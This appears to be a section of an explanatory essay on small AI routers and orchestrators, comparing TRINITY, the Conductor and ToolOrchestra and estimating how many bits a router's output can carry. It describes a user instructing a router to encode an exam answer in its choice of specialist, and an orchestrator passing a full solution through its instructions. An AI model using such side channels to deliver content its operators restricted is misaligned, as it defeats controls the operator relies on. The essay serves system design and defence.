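The coordinator in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has only 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the conversation, but the system discards any text it generates. An added component with about 10,000 parameters reads the coordinator's internal activity, picks one of the seven models and assigns it a role: planning, doing the work or checking it. The chosen model receives a prompt for that role. The process repeats until a model in the checking role accepts the answer, up to a limit of five turns.

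Xu and colleagues state as a principle that the coordinator needn't be as capable as the models it directs. Across four benchmarks, TRINITY averaged 70.4%, compared with 66.0% when GPT-5 took every role. A linear classifier could also identify perfectly which benchmark a question came from, using the coordinator's internal activity. That is a fairly easy test, because programming problems look quite different from multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show that the coordinator could tell a medical question from a veterinary one.

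In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained the other orchestrator, a 7-billion-parameter model called the Conductor, to plan up to five steps for each problem. For each step, the Conductor names a model, writes its instructions in ordinary language and specifies which earlier results that model may read. Training used 960 problems and gave the highest reward to plans that led to a correct answer. The Conductor averaged 77.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best of the models it directs.

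Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version with 3 billion parameters. Both versions learned to choose the same models in the same proportions, so 3 billion parameters were evidently enough for that task. The larger version still solved more programming problems, which the researchers attribute to the better instructions it wrote.

Comparing the two orchestrators supports the same conclusion. On three benchmarks neither had trained on, TRINITY averaged 54.2% and the Conductor 61.9%, while the best single model scored 52.3%. The test conditions appear to have been the same, since nearly all the published single-model scores match. The Conductor is also much larger than TRINITY's coordinator and was trained differently, so its written instructions may explain only part of the gap. Further training let the Conductor call itself to revise a plan after seeing the result, which raised its average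 to 63.0%.

*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator that directs software tools and larger models. The orchestrator scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5. Newer models have since overtaken the ones in all three studies, so the scores matter less than the finding that small orchestrators improved on much larger models.

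These gains give builders a reason to have the router do more. A router that starts by choosing labels may later rewrite queries, then write instructions and combine answers. The coordinator of the Shopify assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a general model that could answer many of the merchants' questions itself. Routing doesn't require a general model, but an operator who judges the system only by the quality of its answers will probably end up using one as the router.

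A system can also become general while all of its parts stay narrow. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that general capability could come from a large collection of AI services, including services that develop new ones, without a single general agent. If he is right, showing that the router is narrow doesn't show that the system is. A system that routes each query to one of three specialists can do only what those specialists can do separately, but an orchestrator with thousands of specialists could chain them to perform tasks that none could perform alone. Testing each specialist separately wouldn't reveal this, so the operator would also have to test combinations.

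### How much the router's output can carry

A router that chooses among three specialists and a rejection has four possible outputs. Each decision therefore carries at most

$$\log_2 4=2\text{ bits},$$

however much the router knows. With $K$ specialists the limit is $\log_2(K+1)$, or about 6.7 bits for a hundred. The average is lower when some outputs are more common than others. If the router sends 40% of queries to law, 30% to finance and 20% to health and rejects 10%, a decision carries about 1.85 bits on average.

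The generality argument fails for a router that outputs only labels. The router may be able to recognise and answer any request, but it can't deliver the answer through a label. Even a very capable model can't fit an explanation of how to write malware into a 2-bit label.

A router can pass on much more information once it can output more than a label. If a language model rewrites users' sentences as dates for the date specialist, each date can carry about 16 bits, because there are 73,049 dates between 1900 and 2099. TRINITY's coordinator chooses from 21 combinations of model and role, which allows about 4.4 bits per turn and 22 bits over five turns. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a free-text instruction of 100 tokens can carry up to about 1,700 bits, which is enough for a complete answer. The Conductor could in principle solve a problem itself, put the solution in its instruction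 and have a worker repeat it.

A router's label can still reveal a short answer. A user might add to a four-option exam question, "Treat this as law if the answer is A, finance if B, health if C, and refuse it if D." A prompted language model might comply, and the user could infer the answer from which specialist replied or from a refusal. WideMLP couldn't do this, because it can neither follow the instruction nor work out the answer. Longer answers would take many queries. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit per letter, and a choice among four labels carries at most two bits, so a text of 1,000 letters would take about 500 queries. An operator could probably detect or block that many.

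The 2-bit limit holds only if nothing else from the router reaches the user or the specialists. A confidence score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places adds as much as 6.7 bits, and an explanation or a clarifying question in the router's own words adds far more. Builders can use fixed wording for refusals and questions, and keep any reasoning in a log that users can't see. The limit also applies only to the router, so if the "legal specialist" is a general model, a user whose request is labeled "law" gets access to that general model.

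The table applies the three meanings of "general" to several routers. The entries are estimates based on each router's design and size, because most of the studies tested the routers only on routing.

| Router | Recognises requests | Could answer them | Can deliver an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date parser | Only valid dates | No | No |
| WideMLP | Only in its three fields | No | No |
| Nearest neighbours with BERT | On most subjects | No | No |
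| TRINITY's coordinator, 0.6B | On most subjects | Some easy ones | No |
| Router from Cao and colleagues, 4B | On most subjects | Many | No, if its reasoning stays hidden |
| Gemma 3 27B, prompted to give a label | On nearly all subjects | Most ordinary ones | Only if the system passes on its text |
| Conductor, 7B | On nearly all subjects | Many | Yes, through its instructions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as orchestrator | On nearly all subjects | Most ordinary ones | Yes |

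### Four checks for a particular router

An operator can use the four checks below to investigate where a router belongs in this table. They are suggestions based on the reasoning above, not established tests.

The builders can test whether the router needs to be a general model by replacing it with smaller and smaller models. They compare the models' errors at the same rate of false rejections and score near-scope queries separately. If a model with 0.6 billion parameters does as well as one with 27 billion, the routing task doesn't need the larger model's general ability, and the operator can remove it without making routing worse. If errors on near-scope queries rise sharply, the builders learn roughly how much understanding is needed to route among these scopes. They could then try redrawing a scope before accepting a larger router, for example by letting the health specialist cover pets.

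**Testing the router alone on the specialists' tasks** measures whether it could answer the queries it forwards. The builders remove the routing prompt and give the router the same exam as the legal, finance and health models. Suppose the legal specialist gets 80% of four-option questions right. A router that gets 27% is close to guessing, while one that gets 75% could nearly replace the specialist. The exam should also include subjects that the operator wants to keep out of the system. A low score isn't conclusive for a fine-tuned language model, because training it to output labels may hide its other abilities without removing them, so the builders should repeat the exam after briefly retraining the router to answer questions.

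Builders can test an orchestrator by comparing the full system with a version in which the router can only pick a specialist, and each specialist receives the user's original words. If the results barely change, the operator can keep the restriction. If they get much worse, the router's text contributes something, which may be a useful division of the task or part of the solution. Reading a sample of the router's instructions should help show which. To enforce the restriction, a program should read the router's scores for the permitted labels and ignore everything else it produces. Telling the router to answer with one word isn't enough, since it may not follow the instruction.

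**One way to judge a router is to consider what someone could do with its stolen weights.** A thief who copied WideMLP would have a program for sorting questions into three fields. A copy of BERT would help to build search engines and classifiers, but it wouldn't answer questions. A thief who copied a prompted 27-billion-parameter model would have a general assistant, because the surrounding program, not the weights, restricts it to labels. Theft adds little danger if the model is already public, as Gemma 3 27B is, but the test still shows what protects the system. One mistake in the surrounding program could let a general model start answering users, while a software fault can't do this to a router whose weights can't answer questions.
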